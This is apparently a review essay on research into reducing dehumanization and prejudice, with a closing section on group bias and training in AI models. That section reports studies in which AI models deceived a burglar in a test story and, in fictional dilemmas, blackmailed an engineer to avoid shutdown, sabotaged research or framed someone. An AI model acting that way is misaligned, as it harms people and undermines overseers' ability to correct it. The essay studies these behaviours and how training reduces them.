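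Zhou, Bowie and colleagues (2024), in *Humanizing animals does not reduce blatant dehumanization by children or adults*, described animals to adults and to children aged 5 to 12 as having feelings, intentions and beliefs. Both groups then saw animals as more similar to humans, but neither dehumanized an out-group less. The study measured blatant dehumanization, whereas Costello and Hodson had measured the subtle kind, and Zhou, Bowie and colleagues infer that the two kinds may need different interventions. The effect Costello and Hodson found may also have been weak, or it may have depended on trait and emotion lists, which are less reliable measures.

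Weakening people's belief in human superiority over animals may be hard to promote as a way to reduce dehumanization, even if it works. In Costello's thesis, non-experts strongly rejected the idea that this belief causes dehumanization or that weakening it could help. Yet those who held the belief more strongly also dehumanized black people more. Hodson and Dhont (2023), in *An integrated psychology of (animalistic) dehumanization requires a focus on human-animal relations*, consider views of animals essential to the study of dehumanization. But there is much less evidence that changing those views reduces dehumanization than there is for contact.

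### People who belong to both groups

Some people already belong to both groups, such as Mexican-Americans or Arab citizens of Israel. They might connect the groups more convincingly than an abstract category like humanity does, since an American can see that a person is both American and Mexican. When such people improve attitudes toward the out-group as a whole, psychologists call this the *gateway-group effect*.

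*Ingroup love, outgroup hate, and the gateway group effect* (Levy, Galinsky and colleagues, 2023) reports three studies of whether attitudes improve when Muslim-Americans or Mexican-Americans are seen as identifying with both Americans and the out-group. The first study measured how strongly participants thought Muslim-Americans identified with each. The experiments described the group as identifying with both, mainly as American, or mainly with the out-group. Reading about people who openly identified with both improved participants' attitudes toward that group and toward the wider out-group, such as Mexicans in Mexico.

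The football and cricket leagues mostly failed to produce this kind of spread. A dual identity keeps the out-group label visible, so people cannot easily treat a Mexican-American as an exception who isn't really Mexican. However, the researchers measured attitudes rather than perceived humanity, and studied only how a majority sees a minority.

Dual identity can also provoke suspicion. Levy and colleagues cite research in which people reacted as negatively to those who strongly identified with both groups as to those who identified only with the out-group. In another study, participants punished people with dual identities whom they saw as loyal only to the out-group. If acceptance depends on showing loyalty, the method puts the burden on the minority, and a Muslim-American who criticizes American policy may no longer help connect the two groups.

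### A lasting identification with all humanity

Some people think of themselves as part of humanity for years, not only when a questionnaire briefly prompts them to. Researchers call this disposition *identification with all humanity*. *The role of early intergroup experiences for identification with all humanity* (Hamer and McFarland, 2023) defines it as a bond with, and concern for, people all over the world. The paper reports that people who score higher on it dehumanize out-groups less, support human rights more, and are more forgiving toward their nation's former enemies.

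People who identify with all humanity are also more empathic and open to experience, and less ethnocentric, so these traits may be what makes them humane, rather than the identification itself. Interviews with people who rescued Jews during the Second World War also leave the cause unclear. The rescuers repeatedly spoke of belonging to one human family, but they were asked years later why they had risked their lives, and they may have formed that belief after the rescues.

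People can identify strongly with both humanity and their nation. Among the 168 people whom Carmona and colleagues surveyed, those who cared more about being human also cared more about their nationality (a correlation of .62). Some of that correlation may come from people who tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire proposes. Those who identified more as human also chose to help migrants in more of the survey's ten situations, even after the researchers accounted for political views and general altruism. But the average participant chose to help in nearly nine of them, which left little room for a difference to show.

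Hamer and McFarland asked 313 American students and a representative sample of 1,000 Poles about their early years. Those who remembered more diverse surroundings, friends from other groups, and giving or receiving help across group lines identified more with humanity as adults, even after accounting for traits such as empathy and ethnocentrism. The result fits the research on contact, but adults who value humanity may also be more likely to remember these experiences.

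A few interventions have raised identification with humanity, at least for a time. Germans who imagined an online chat with a Paraguayan identified with humanity more than a control group did. In another experiment, people who saw posters of the globe or of foreign flags showed more concern for humanity than a control group and gave more money to global and local charities. Identification also rose among adults who took a nine-week course in compassion. As Hamer and McFarland describe them, none of these studies measured dehumanization, so it is uncertain whether raising identification with humanity would also make people see others as more human.

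### Forgiveness and excuses

Appeals to common humanity treat both sides alike, which causes problems when one has wronged the other. Greenaway, Quinn and Louis (2011) reported that such appeals made victims of historical atrocities more forgiving but less willing to act collectively. Wohl and Branscombe (2005) found that people assigned perpetrators less collective guilt when reminded of human identity than when reminded of group identity.

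Both effects follow from the common in-group identity model. To demand compensation or land, people have to think of themselves as a group with a claim against another group. If they think only of "we humans", they have no opponent and no group of their own to organize. There is the same worry that friendly contact weakens the demands of disadvantaged groups, although the correlations are tiny. Forgiveness may still be worth having, especially where the alternative is revenge. But a government that appeals to common humanity before it has returned what it took is asking its victims to give up the group identity that is their best means of getting it back.

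Appeals to common humanity can also benefit perpetrators. Morton and Postmes (2011) found that people who perceived shared humanity with others defended their own group's harm more on moral grounds. A member of the perpetrator group may reason that all humans are capable of cruelty, so his group did nothing unusual. He may also expect forgiveness from others who are "only human" like him. Costello similarly suggests that reminders of our animal nature make prejudice seem excusable.

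The effect of appealing to common humanity probably depends on what people take "human" to mean. Greenaway and Louis reported in 2010 that presenting humans as hostile could make members of perpetrator groups less likely to see discrimination as legitimate. This is the opposite of what one would expect if people used human cruelty as an excuse. Perhaps some people take the idea that humans are cruel as permission to discriminate, while others take it as a warning against doing so.

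Lasting identification with humanity does not always make people politically passive. Hamer and McFarland cite a study from the COVID-19 pandemic in which people who identified more with humanity were more willing to put pressure on politicians. But those people were acting for others and had no grievance of their own to set aside. For groups that have suffered injustice, a dual identity may be safer than a single shared one, because it lets people claim membership in the larger group while still speaking as members of the group that was wronged.

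## Which interventions do best side by side, and how long do the effects last?

Individuation, contact, perspective-taking and common-humanity framing are hard to rank from separate experiments. In one, students in Bologna rated a rival university on a list of traits, and in another, Iraqi footballers voted for a sportsmanship prize. The first could show a larger effect only because the prejudice was milder or the outcome was easier to change. An *intervention tournament* removes most of these differences. Researchers recruit one pool of people, randomly assign each person to one of many treatments or a single control group, and ask everyone the same questions afterwards.

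Sharing the control group also saves money. With 210 people per group, ten separate experiments would need 4,200 participants, while a tournament of ten treatments needs 11 × 210 = 2,310. But ten comparisons give luck ten chances. If none of the treatments did anything and the comparisons were independent, at least one would still come out significant

1 - 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

of the time. The winner's effect also tends to look too large, because good luck may have helped it win. Researchers therefore need to test the winner again in a new sample.

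### Ten messages about Muslims

Gallardo and colleagues held such a tournament with 2,349 non-Muslims in the United States, about two thirds of them Democrats. The researchers chose the treatments together with an American Muslim advocacy organization. The winner was a three-minute video in which young Muslims read out and laugh at hateful comments that people had posted under a news report about a fire at a Muslim preschool in Florida. Compared with people who saw nothing, viewers dehumanized Muslims less (d = 0.25) and gave less support to policies such as surveillance of mosques (d = 0.23).

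None of the other nine treatments had a significant effect on either outcome. Three videos full of statistics, about Muslims and violence, Muslims' contribution to America and the lives of Muslim women, reduced dehumanization by 0.15, 0.14 and 0.13 standard deviations. An article on how often Muslims condemn terrorism reduced it by 0.10, and a video about a community that walks with an elderly Muslim woman after someone harassed her reduced it by 0.09. A Muslim woman's argument that headscarves are not oppressive and an exercise about good deeds by Muslim and Christian organizations each reduced it by 0.03. Two videos slightly increased dehumanization, one about a football player who converted to Islam (0.02) and one about a girl who overcomes her fear of public speaking and turns out to be Muslim (0.09).

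This ranking is uncertain. The average dehumanization score was -0.17 after the winning video and -0.06 after the video about violence. By a rough calculation, a gap of that size would arise about one time in six even if the two videos worked equally well. The winning video's p-value of .006 is also slightly above the .005 that a strict correction for ten comparisons would require.

The researchers also measured prejudice toward Muslims, and none of the ten treatments changed it significantly. This is mild evidence that the winning video did more than make Muslims likeable. But the trait words in the dehumanization score, such as "savage", are partly insults, so the score may also reflect dislike.

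#### The same video without the laughter

Gallardo and colleagues had thought humour might explain why the winning video worked, since people see a sense of humour as distinctively human. In a second, preregistered experiment, 677 people watched one of three videos, each about 90 seconds long. One was a shortened version of the winning video. Another used the same footage without the jokes and laughter, so that the young Muslims read the comments and reacted seriously. The control group watched an educational film about a national park, which is a better control than no video because every group then watches something.

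Both versions reduced dehumanization, by d = 0.32 with the laughter and 0.31 without it. The effect replicated in a new sample, was no smaller than in the tournament, and did not depend on the jokes. Meeting some relatable young Muslims on screen may be enough, which would make the video a form of contact through the media.

The effect on policy views did not replicate (d = 0.06 with the laughter, 0.02 without). The first result may still have been real, because the researchers had switched from four policies to seven, and a sample of this size would miss a true effect of 0.23 about three times in ten. Across both experiments combined, the effect was 0.29 on dehumanization and 0.14 on policy views.

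The researchers explored whether laughter makes the message easier to dismiss. Viewers of the funny version were more inclined to treat it as a joke than viewers of the serious one, and they thought Muslims took hate speech less seriously. But the serious version, which people dismissed less, still did not change their policy views, so this cannot be the whole explanation. People found the serious version much harsher in tone, which may have lost it some support. A simpler possibility is that people can see Muslims as more human and still want fewer of them to immigrate.

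#### One month later

The researchers could afford to follow up only the winning video and the control group. After a month, the difference in dehumanization between them had shrunk to d = 0.10 and was not significant, and the difference in policy support was 0.01. The follow-up sample was too small to show whether the effect on dehumanization had vanished. It could reliably detect only an effect of about 0.41 or more, which is larger than the video's effect on the first day. By a rough calculation, the data are consistent with a remaining effect anywhere from -0.12 to 0.32, so the effect could have disappeared or persisted in full. Reliably detecting a true effect of 0.10 would have taken more than ten times as many people.

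Following up only the winning intervention also meant that this design could not detect delayed effects of the others. A statistic that makes little impression at first might change someone's mind after she has thought about it for a while.

### Correcting beliefs about the other party

People who think another group sees them as less than human tend to dehumanize that group in return. Interrupting this pattern is promising among American Democrats and Republicans, because they overestimate the other side's contempt. In a national survey by Samantha Moore-Berg and colleagues, partisans thought the other party dehumanized them nearly three times as much as it really did (186% more).

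In *Reducing Explicit Blatant Dehumanization by Correcting Exaggerated Meta-Perceptions* (2022), Landry, Schooler and colleagues told partisans about this survey. Participants first read an explanation of dehumanization and saw the ascent scale. They then learned that members of each party see their opponents as more human than those opponents expect.

The researchers tested this in three preregistered experiments with 4,154 people. In the first, dehumanization of the other party fell by d = 0.48, or 0.40 after adjusting for dislike. But only treated participants had to answer comprehension questions, and the researchers removed the 169 who failed, which screened careless readers out of the treated group only. In the second experiment, control participants had to pass the same questions after giving their ratings, and the effect remained in this fairer comparison.

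The second experiment also tested a rival correction, which told partisans that the other side likes them more than they think. The correction about humanity lowered dehumanization by 0.49 points on a standardized scale and coldness toward the other party by 9 points out of 100. The correction about liking lowered dehumanization by 0.31 points and coldness by 14. Each correction reduced the attitude it addressed more than the other correction did. This supports the idea that dehumanization and dislike are partly separate, but the same pattern would appear if participants simply moved their answers toward whatever they had just read about.

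The third experiment used a sample designed to represent American partisans, and 2,127 people answered again about six days later. Over that time, the correction's effect on dehumanization fell from 0.56 to 0.32, and its effect on dislike fell faster, from 0.43 to 0.16. Participants also became slightly more comfortable with having an opponent as their doctor or their child's teacher (0.16 at first, 0.10 a week later). They became slightly less willing to harm the country to hurt the other party (0.10), but this effect was no longer significant after a week. The benefits were smaller for Republicans, whose feelings toward Democrats were no warmer after a week.

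Across the three experiments, the correction moved ascent ratings by about 16 points. That is a large effect for a few paragraphs of text, but one reason for caution is that the control groups received nothing. Treated participants filled in the ascent scale just after reading what it measures and how other people had answered it, so some may have given the answer they thought a decent person would give. Landry and colleagues acknowledge that mentioning dehumanization could have produced part of the effect. A better control group would read about dehumanization and the scale without the correction. More than half of the effect remained a week later, which wanting to look good in the moment does not easily explain, though participants may have remembered what the scale was for.

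Results on how long such corrections last are mixed. In research reviewed in *You are not like the rest of them* (Carriere, Hallenbeck and colleagues, 2024), one correction of beliefs about the other party lost its effect within a week. Another, which told partisans how little their opponents supported political violence, still reduced the partisans' own willingness to use violence a month later. Carriere and colleagues also doubt that corrections would work well outside experiments, because people rarely learn what the other side really thinks and can dismiss a poll as fake news.

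They therefore ran two experiments using an individual instead of a statistic. Participants encountered an atypical member of the other party who either confirmed or contradicted participants' beliefs about how that party saw them. When the person contradicted these beliefs, participants dehumanized that person less and were more curious about them, but were no more willing to interact with them again.

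### Does it help to learn that the other side sees you as human?

*Meta-humanization* is the belief that another group sees one's own group as fully human. In 2016, Nour Kteily and co-workers gave Americans an article suggesting that Muslims in the Middle East recognized Americans' humanity, and the readers dehumanized Muslims less. Experiments like this need a neutral control group, because if one group reads that the other side respects them and another reads that it despises them, the insult alone could account for any difference between the two.

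In four of the five studies that measured dehumanization, Pavetich and Stathi (2021) found that the same kind of message did not reduce it compared with a neutral control. Landry and colleagues point out that those participants already dehumanized the out-group relatively little; the dehumanization score in Landry's control groups was 97% higher. The message's effect may also depend on whether people actually exaggerate the other side's contempt, since there is otherwise little to correct.

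Kosovo is a harder test because Serbian forces killed about 10,000 Kosovo Albanians in 1998 and 1999. In *Ameliorating War's Shadows*, Borinca, Stathi and Gkinopoulos (2025) gave Kosovo Albanians a short report of a made-up scientific study. In one version, Serbs rated themselves and Kosovo Albanians equally evolved and civilized, at 96 out of 100. In the other, Serbs gave Kosovo Albanians only 67. A control group read nothing.

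| What participants read | Dehumanization of Serbs (1 to 7) | Willingness for contact (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Serbs see you as equally human | 3.13 | 5.01 |
| Serbs see you as less human | 5.16 | 3.08 |
| Nothing | 5.14 | 3.49 |

With 67 people in each group, the respectful version reduced dehumanization by about 1.9 standard deviations compared with reading nothing. The insulting version had no effect on dehumanization, presumably because it told people what they already believed.

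So the benefit does not come from the insult, but the size of the benefit is hard to believe. No other intervention with a comparable sample had nearly as large an effect, and this one was a single paragraph about a former enemy. Some of the reported figures are also hard to reconcile. Willingness for contact averaged 5.01 among people who read the respectful version, yet the researchers estimate it at 4.56 for those with few disturbing war memories and 3.76 for those with many. Their adjustment for earlier contact with Serbs seems too small to explain why both estimates are below the average.

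In a further experiment with 201 people, the researchers dropped the neutral group because it had matched the insulted group in the previous one. The two groups had matched on dehumanization, but the insult had lowered willingness for contact. The second experiment therefore cannot show how much of a difference in willingness for contact comes from the respectful version raising it and how much from the insult lowering it. The results do suggest that people with many disturbing memories of the war benefit least, since the respectful version lowered dehumanization by only 0.54 points among them, compared with 1.85 among those with few.

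Borinca and colleagues did not follow up with participants to see whether the effects lasted. A follow-up would have shown little, because they told participants after the experiment that the study of Serbs' views was fictional, as research ethics requires. A real programme could use such a message only if Serbs really do see Kosovo Albanians as more human than Kosovo Albanians think.

### Exposing a double standard

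The longest-lasting result comes from an exercise that points out a double standard in how people assign blame. After a terrorist attack by a Muslim, many people hold Muslims in general partly responsible, though they would not blame Christians in general for an attack by a Christian. Bruneau, Kteily and Falk (2018), in *Interventions Highlighting Hypocrisy Reduce Collective Blame of Muslims*, compared this exercise with other interventions. Many of them failed, and this one did best.

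Emile Bruneau then turned the idea into an interactive exercise, which he describes in *Reaching the Heart by Changing the Mind*, an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. Participants read about three attacks by white supremacists, including the murder of nine black churchgoers in 2015. After each, they say how responsible they and white Americans are. Next they read that the Ku Klux Klan burns about 50 crosses a year, and say how responsible mainstream Christians are. Finally, they read short profiles of three ordinary Muslims, including a woman who owns a bakery in southern France, and say how responsible each is for an attack by a Muslim extremist.

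The intervention leaves participants to notice their own hypocrisy. Someone who has just answered "not at all" for herself and other Christians can hardly blame the baker without seeing the inconsistency, and the easiest way to resolve it is to blame Muslims less.

Bruneau, Kteily and Urbiola (2020), in *A collective blame hypocrisy intervention enduringly reduces hostility towards Muslims*, tested the exercise in Spain in a preregistered study with a matched control condition. The exercise reduced collective blame, which in turn reduced hostility toward Muslims. They report that the effects were still present one month and one year later, and that a second study replicated the benefits. The exercise worked best for people who care about being consistent.

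An effect lasting a year would be remarkable for an exercise that takes about a minute, but the later evidence is weaker than the word "enduringly" suggests. Reynolds reports for the British Psychological Society that collective blame was significantly lower after a month, but that there was only a trend after a year. The main results also concern blame and anti-Muslim sentiment, not how human Muslims seem, and blame can fall without Muslims seeming any more human. Someone may decide that a Muslim baker in France is innocent of a bombing in Paris without thinking any more about what goes on in her mind.

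In the tournament by Gallardo and colleagues, the intervention most similar to the exercise had participants read about charitable acts by Muslims and then by Christians, and rate how much the acts should reflect on each group as a whole. It had reduced hostility toward Muslims in earlier research, but its effect on dehumanization in the tournament was 0.03. It may have done little because people find a double standard about praise less embarrassing than one about blame.

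### How rarely researchers measure later effects or behaviour

Paluck, Porat and colleagues (2021), in *Prejudice Reduction*, reviewed 418 randomized experiments from 2007 to 2019. The experiments measured prejudice, not dehumanization specifically, but they included many of the same methods. About three quarters (319) tested at least one *light-touch* intervention, which is cheap, easy to carry out and takes less than ten minutes. Of these, about 26 (8%) measured people at least a day later and about 3 (1%) a month later. Across all 418 experiments, only 7% of the outcomes were behaviour.

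The average effect was 0.36, but smaller studies found much larger effects. The average was 0.61 where the treated group had 25 people or fewer and 0.19 where it had 78 or more. As with the contact trials, the most likely reason is that unsuccessful studies went unpublished. The larger studies still show a small benefit, although extending the trend in the laboratory experiments beyond the data would put the effect at zero in a study of unlimited size.

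Light-touch interventions had an average effect of 0.16 in the largest studies. This is similar to the results of the tournament of messages about Muslims, where nine effects were between -0.09 and 0.15 and one was 0.25, with about 210 people per group. Imagined contact had an average effect of 0.37 across all studies but only 0.12 in the large ones. When many laboratories repeated one classic experiment on imagined contact, they found an effect of 0.10, compared with 0.86 in the original. Films, songs and stories had the largest average effect in large studies, 0.38, but only five such studies tested them.

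The next table compares the main interventions. Most of the figures come from separate experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Intervention | Outcome | Size (d unless stated) | Longest follow-up | Did behaviour change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five extra labels for students at a rival university | Human traits | 1.18 | None | Not measured |
| Report that Serbs see Kosovo Albanians as human | Dehumanization of Serbs | About 1.9 | None | Not measured |
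| Imagining a meeting with a homeless person | Human traits | 0.52 | None | Not measured |
| Personal details about a political opponent | Ascent rating of that person | About 0.3 | None | Slightly milder replies, but doubtful |
| Correcting beliefs about the other party | Dehumanization of the other party | 0.56 | About 6 days: 0.32 | Not measured |
| Video of young Muslims reading hateful comments | Dehumanization of Muslims | 0.29 over two experiments | 1 month: 0.10, not significant | Not measured |
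| Doorstep conversations about immigrants | Prejudice and policy views | 0.08 | About 4.5 months | Not measured |
| Mixed football teams in Iraq | Behaviour toward Muslims | 26 points more likely to vote for a Muslim | 6 months | Yes on the pitch, not detectably elsewhere |
| Exercise on collective blame | Blame of Muslims and hostility | Reduced | 1 year, weaker by then | Main results concern attitudes |

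The table omits the semester of online meetings between American and Muslim students because nobody randomly assigned the students. Among the interventions in the table, the largest effects came from experiments that measured people within minutes, mostly in small groups. The size of an effect on the first day is probably a poor guide to whether it will still be there a year later.

### What could make an effect last

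People see and hear many other things in the weeks after a single message, so repeating it might help its effects last, but there is little evidence for this. Paluck and colleagues frequently found that long, intensive programmes had little effect on attitudes weeks or months later, while brief laboratory exercises appeared to have large effects. Researchers tested the long programmes in harder settings, with better measures and more people, so these results don't show that repetition is useless. A fair test would randomly assign people to see the same material once or several times, then measure both groups a month later. None of the experiments on the video, the corrections or the report about Serbs did this.

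*Active effort* might also help, since people may remember a conclusion better when they reach it themselves. The exercise on collective blame fits this idea. So does the finding that it works best for people who value consistency, since they may keep correcting themselves afterwards, but the researchers measured that trait and did not assign it. The exercise about good deeds took just as much effort and did almost nothing for dehumanization, so effort alone is not enough. To test the effect of effort, researchers could have some people discover the double standard by answering the questions and tell others about it directly.

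The evidence is somewhat better for *supportive norms*, people's ideas of what others in their own group do and approve of. A norm can keep working after the intervention ends, because friends and colleagues go on expressing it. In the review by Paluck and colleagues, interventions that used peers had an average effect of 0.31 when researchers measured at least a day later, compared with 0.26 straight away. The two averages come from different studies, though, and only seven studies measured a later effect.

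One of the few studies to track real behaviour over time also tested norms. In an experiment Kevin Munger published in 2017, automated Twitter accounts rebuked men who repeatedly used a racist slur against other users. Each account appeared to belong to either a black or a white man and had either many or few followers. Only rebukes from apparently white accounts with many followers reduced the abuse, and that effect faded over two months. Some of the men became more abusive. Even an effective rebuke apparently needs repeating, and it has to come from someone the abuser sees as a member of his own group.

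Small changes could also sustain themselves. Landry and colleagues suggest that partisans who dehumanize the other side less may be more willing to meet its members, and that pleasant meetings could then reduce dehumanization further. They have not tested this. If the first meeting is an argument, it could just as well increase dehumanization and make people less willing to meet again. Testing this would take months, because researchers would have to record whom people meet after the correction and then measure their views again.

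## Have these interventions been tried on AI models?

A researcher who tests an intervention on a language model can start every run from an identical copy, which avoids the problem of human participants dropping out or volunteering because they already agree. Language models first learn to continue text by training on enormous amounts of human writing, and they can pick up the group biases in it. The result is called a *base model*, which developers usually train further on examples of good answers and ratings of its own answers.

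### Do models favour an in-group?

In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (2024), Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues gave 77 models the beginnings of sentences, such as "We are", to complete. Nearly all the base models, and some models with further training, showed clear favouritism toward the in-group and hostility toward out-groups. But a model that completes such a sentence may only be imitating the kind of person who would write it.

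Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, tested decisions instead. They adapted the psychologist Henri Tajfel's *minimal-group* experiment, published in 1970, in which schoolboys divided rewards between other boys and favoured their own group, even though the groups were meaningless. The researchers randomly split 64 agents into two equal groups. Each agent ran on gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and had a personal profile and a memory of earlier rounds.

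In each round, an agent divided points between two others by choosing one of 13 columns in a payoff table. It had no information about the recipients except their groups, and received no points itself. In one table, column 1 gave 18 points to the first recipient and 6 to the second, column 7 gave 12 to each, and column 13 gave 7 to the first and 18 to the second. When the recipients came from different groups, the in-group member was always first, so choosing a low-numbered column favoured the in-group. Two other tables varied how many points the out-group lost through favouritism.

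In a second condition, all 64 agents formed one group, and the researchers told them that the other group was entirely human. The table below gives the average column chosen.

| Out-group's loss per point the in-group gains | Agents only: one recipient from each group | Agents only: both from own group | Other group human: one from each group | Other group human: both from own group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
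| About 2 points | 4.67 | 6.78 | 6.73 | 6.70 |
| 1 point | 4.17 | 6.84 | 6.72 | 6.91 |
| About half a point | 2.84 | 6.78 | 6.95 | 7.05 |

When both groups were agents, the bias was significant in all three tables. The average choice, 4.17, is close to column 4, which gives 15 points to the in-group member and 9 to the other. The bias disappeared when the other group was human. Wang and colleagues also swapped the rows of the middle table, and the choices moved to the other end, so the agents weren't just favouring low numbers.

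The largest bias, in the last row, may also come from agents choosing the larger total. In that table, column 1 gives 5 points in total and column 7 gives -4, so this preference would move choices away from the middle. It can't explain the first row, where favouring the in-group lowered the total.

It is less clear that the agents treated AIs as their in-group. Their profiles described them as boarding-school pupils with names and hobbies, not as AIs. The model, gpt-4o-mini, was almost certainly trained on descriptions of Tajfel's famous experiment, so the agents may have reproduced its result. The word "human" could also have prompted the model to give the answer that developers reward.

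The researchers' explanation is that models learn a norm of treating humans fairly, which applies only when an agent believes it is dealing with a human. In further runs, the bias against humans returned only after the researchers tampered with that belief. If they are right, the fairness is fragile, because an agent that negotiates by email often can't tell whether the other party is a person.

### A preference for text that models wrote

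Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, looked for bias against humans without mentioning groups. They took human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 research papers and 250 films, and had five language models write their own versions. The same models then chose between the human's description and a model's, for example to recommend one of two products to a client.

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt the results from the researchers' stored data. On average across all pairings of writer and chooser, the models chose the model-written version about 78% of the time for products, 61% for paper abstracts and 63% for films. The models differed most from people on GPT-4's product descriptions, which the models chose between 77% and 95% of the time and human judges chose 36% of the time.

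Many of the choices also depended on which text came first. Each model saw each pair in both orders, so this habit pulls the results toward 50% and can hide a preference. Suppose a model picks the first text in 80% of its choices regardless of content, and picks the model-written text in 90% of the rest. It will choose the model-written text

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58%

of the time, which makes a strong preference look slight.

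Better writing might explain some of the preference. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *AI-AI Bias*, the preprint of the same work, reported that research assistants also chose GPT-4's paper abstracts over the originals 60% of the time. They therefore considered the evidence of discrimination inconclusive for papers, but not for products, where people more often chose the human-written descriptions. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, add that the human texts were not a weak comparison, since sellers often hire professionals to write product descriptions and academics work hard on their abstracts.

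These results don't establish that the models were favouring their own kind. Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, points out that nobody told the models who had written each text, so the result may not depend on recognizing an AI author. The researchers favour a halo effect as the explanation, in which a text's style improves a model's judgment of the product. Familiarity may also explain the result. Żatuchin cites work by Wataoka and co-workers in which models gave higher scores to text that was predictable to them, whoever had written it.

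Żatuchin tested whether models favour their own writing most, as one might expect if they were loyal to authors like themselves. The test compared choices in which a model judged its own text with all other choices, adjusting for how attractive each writer's text was and how readily each chooser picked model-written text. The estimated extra preference for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval -0.8 to 4.6). That interval allows for a small effect, but not one close to the gap of 41 to 59 points between models and people on GPT-4's product descriptions.

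A model's preference for familiar prose can still cost human sellers money, but it isn't dehumanization, and telling the model about the seller's hobbies may not help. Rewriting both texts in the same style could reduce the preference. Żatuchin reports that Chen and co-workers used this method to reduce models' preference for their own answers by a third to a half. Researchers could test whether authorship itself matters by randomly labeling the same description as written by a human or an AI.

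### Contact, perspectives and overlap

*Breaking Bias, Building Bridges* (2024) is the most direct attempt to give models something like intergroup contact. The researchers measured bias in three open models, LLaMA 2, Tulu and NousHermes, using 108,000 prompts that simulated social contact with members of different groups. They then trained the models on such prompts paired with unbiased answers. One pass through this training data reduced bias in LLaMA 2 by up to 40%.

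The comparison with human contact is loose, though. Mousa's footballers spent two months with their Muslim teammates without being given the correct answers to the survey, whereas the models were trained on those answers. Researchers could check whether the contact scenarios contributed anything by training a control model on the same unbiased answers without them. It would be better still to train a model on cooperative encounters that include no judgment of the group, then ask it about other members of that group. Newer tests of simulated contact are hard to find.

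Perspective-taking is easier to imitate, since a prompt can ask for it. In *Multi-Persona Thinking for Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) had models reason about a question from contrasting social identities, such as male and female, and from a neutral viewpoint. The viewpoints then interacted over several rounds so that the models could find and correct biased judgments. On two standard bias tests, this reduced bias more than existing prompting methods, without damaging the models' core reasoning.

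The improvement may come from the repeated checking more than from the identities. Three neutral reviewers who criticized each other's answers for the same number of rounds would make a useful control. The method also shares a weakness with experiments that ask people to imagine someone's perspective, because nobody from the group supplies any information. A model that reasons "as a woman" draws on what it has already learned about women, including stereotypes. The method's effect also ends with the conversation, unless the developer adds the prompt to each new one.

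#### Self-other overlap

*Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024) reports a more radical approach, which changes a model's internal workings. It resembles the proposal that perspective-taking works by making people's ideas of themselves and others overlap. When a model processes a sentence, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*. The researchers ran the model on a sentence about itself and on a matching sentence about someone else, and measured how far apart the two sets of activations were:

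D(A_self, A_other)

They then adjusted the model's weights, the numbers that training sets, to make D smaller. A common choice for D is the average squared difference. With invented activations of only two numbers each, if the sentence about the model produces (0.8, 0.2) and the one about Bob produces (0.2, 0.6), then

D = [(0.8 - 0.2)² + (0.2 - 0.6)²] / 2 = 0.26.

If training moves them to (0.6, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.4), D falls to 0.01.

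The researchers tested whether this affected behaviour with a story in which Bob, a burglar, asks the model which room to search for its most expensive possession. They counted it as deception if the model sent him to the room with the cheap one. They trained each model five times with different random seeds and tested each version on 250 examples.

| Model | Deceptive answers before | Deceptive answers after |
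|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% | 17.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 9.3% |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 2.7% |

These are large changes, and all the training together took about 65 minutes. But a model that directs a burglar to the valuables isn't necessarily showing more concern for others, since a person who sends him to the wrong room isn't showing a lack of it. The model may have come to treat Bob's goal as its own. Training that rewards only overlap can also reduce D by blurring the distinction between self and other, which is often needed to work out what someone else thinks. For example, if Bob believes the cheap vase is valuable, predicting what he will take requires taking his mistake into account.

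Unlike the training on simulated contact, this method doesn't require anyone to supply the right answers. Researchers would test an intervention against dehumanization more directly if they used the method on sentences about in-group and out-group members, then measured how fairly the model divided resources between people it had not encountered in training.

### Does trained concern carry over to new situations?

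Learning about Alex improved people's view of her far more than their view of her friends, and had no effect on their view of her party. The effects of training a model may be equally narrow. The best evidence on this is about harmful behaviour in general rather than bias against groups.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had described the year before. In fictional dilemmas, AI models sometimes did serious harm to reach a goal, for example by blackmailing an engineer to prevent their own shutdown. The researchers trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different material and measured how often they blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. The amount of training material is given in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

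| Additional training | Amount | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| An AI behaves well in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about ethics in the answers | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on examples of good behaviour alone had little effect, even though the examples closely resembled the tests. Examples that also gave reasons worked much better. In the last row's examples, the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. These were much less like the tests, but they worked as well as 28 times as much of the test-like material. This result depended on the quality of the advice. Before training, Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how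 it should behave and why. Without this step, the rate of harmful choices was 19%.

The advice also improved results on a broader automated audit, whereas training on dilemmas like those in the tests mostly just improved the test scores. In a separate experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of such documents lasted through later training by trial and error.

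However, the training may change only how the model behaves as a character called Claude. Before the new training, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in a story had another name. Even after training on the constitution, models gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". A model could therefore express concern for refugees when it answers as Claude, but less when a company gives it another name and a quota to meet.

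Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, found that improvements can spread in other models too. AI agents developed training methods for ten problems, including deception and flattery, and their best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer conversations and on larger models. Each problem already had public tests with clear scores. Applying this approach to dehumanization would first require building such tests, and the trouble psychologists have had with trait and emotion lists suggests that this would not be easy.

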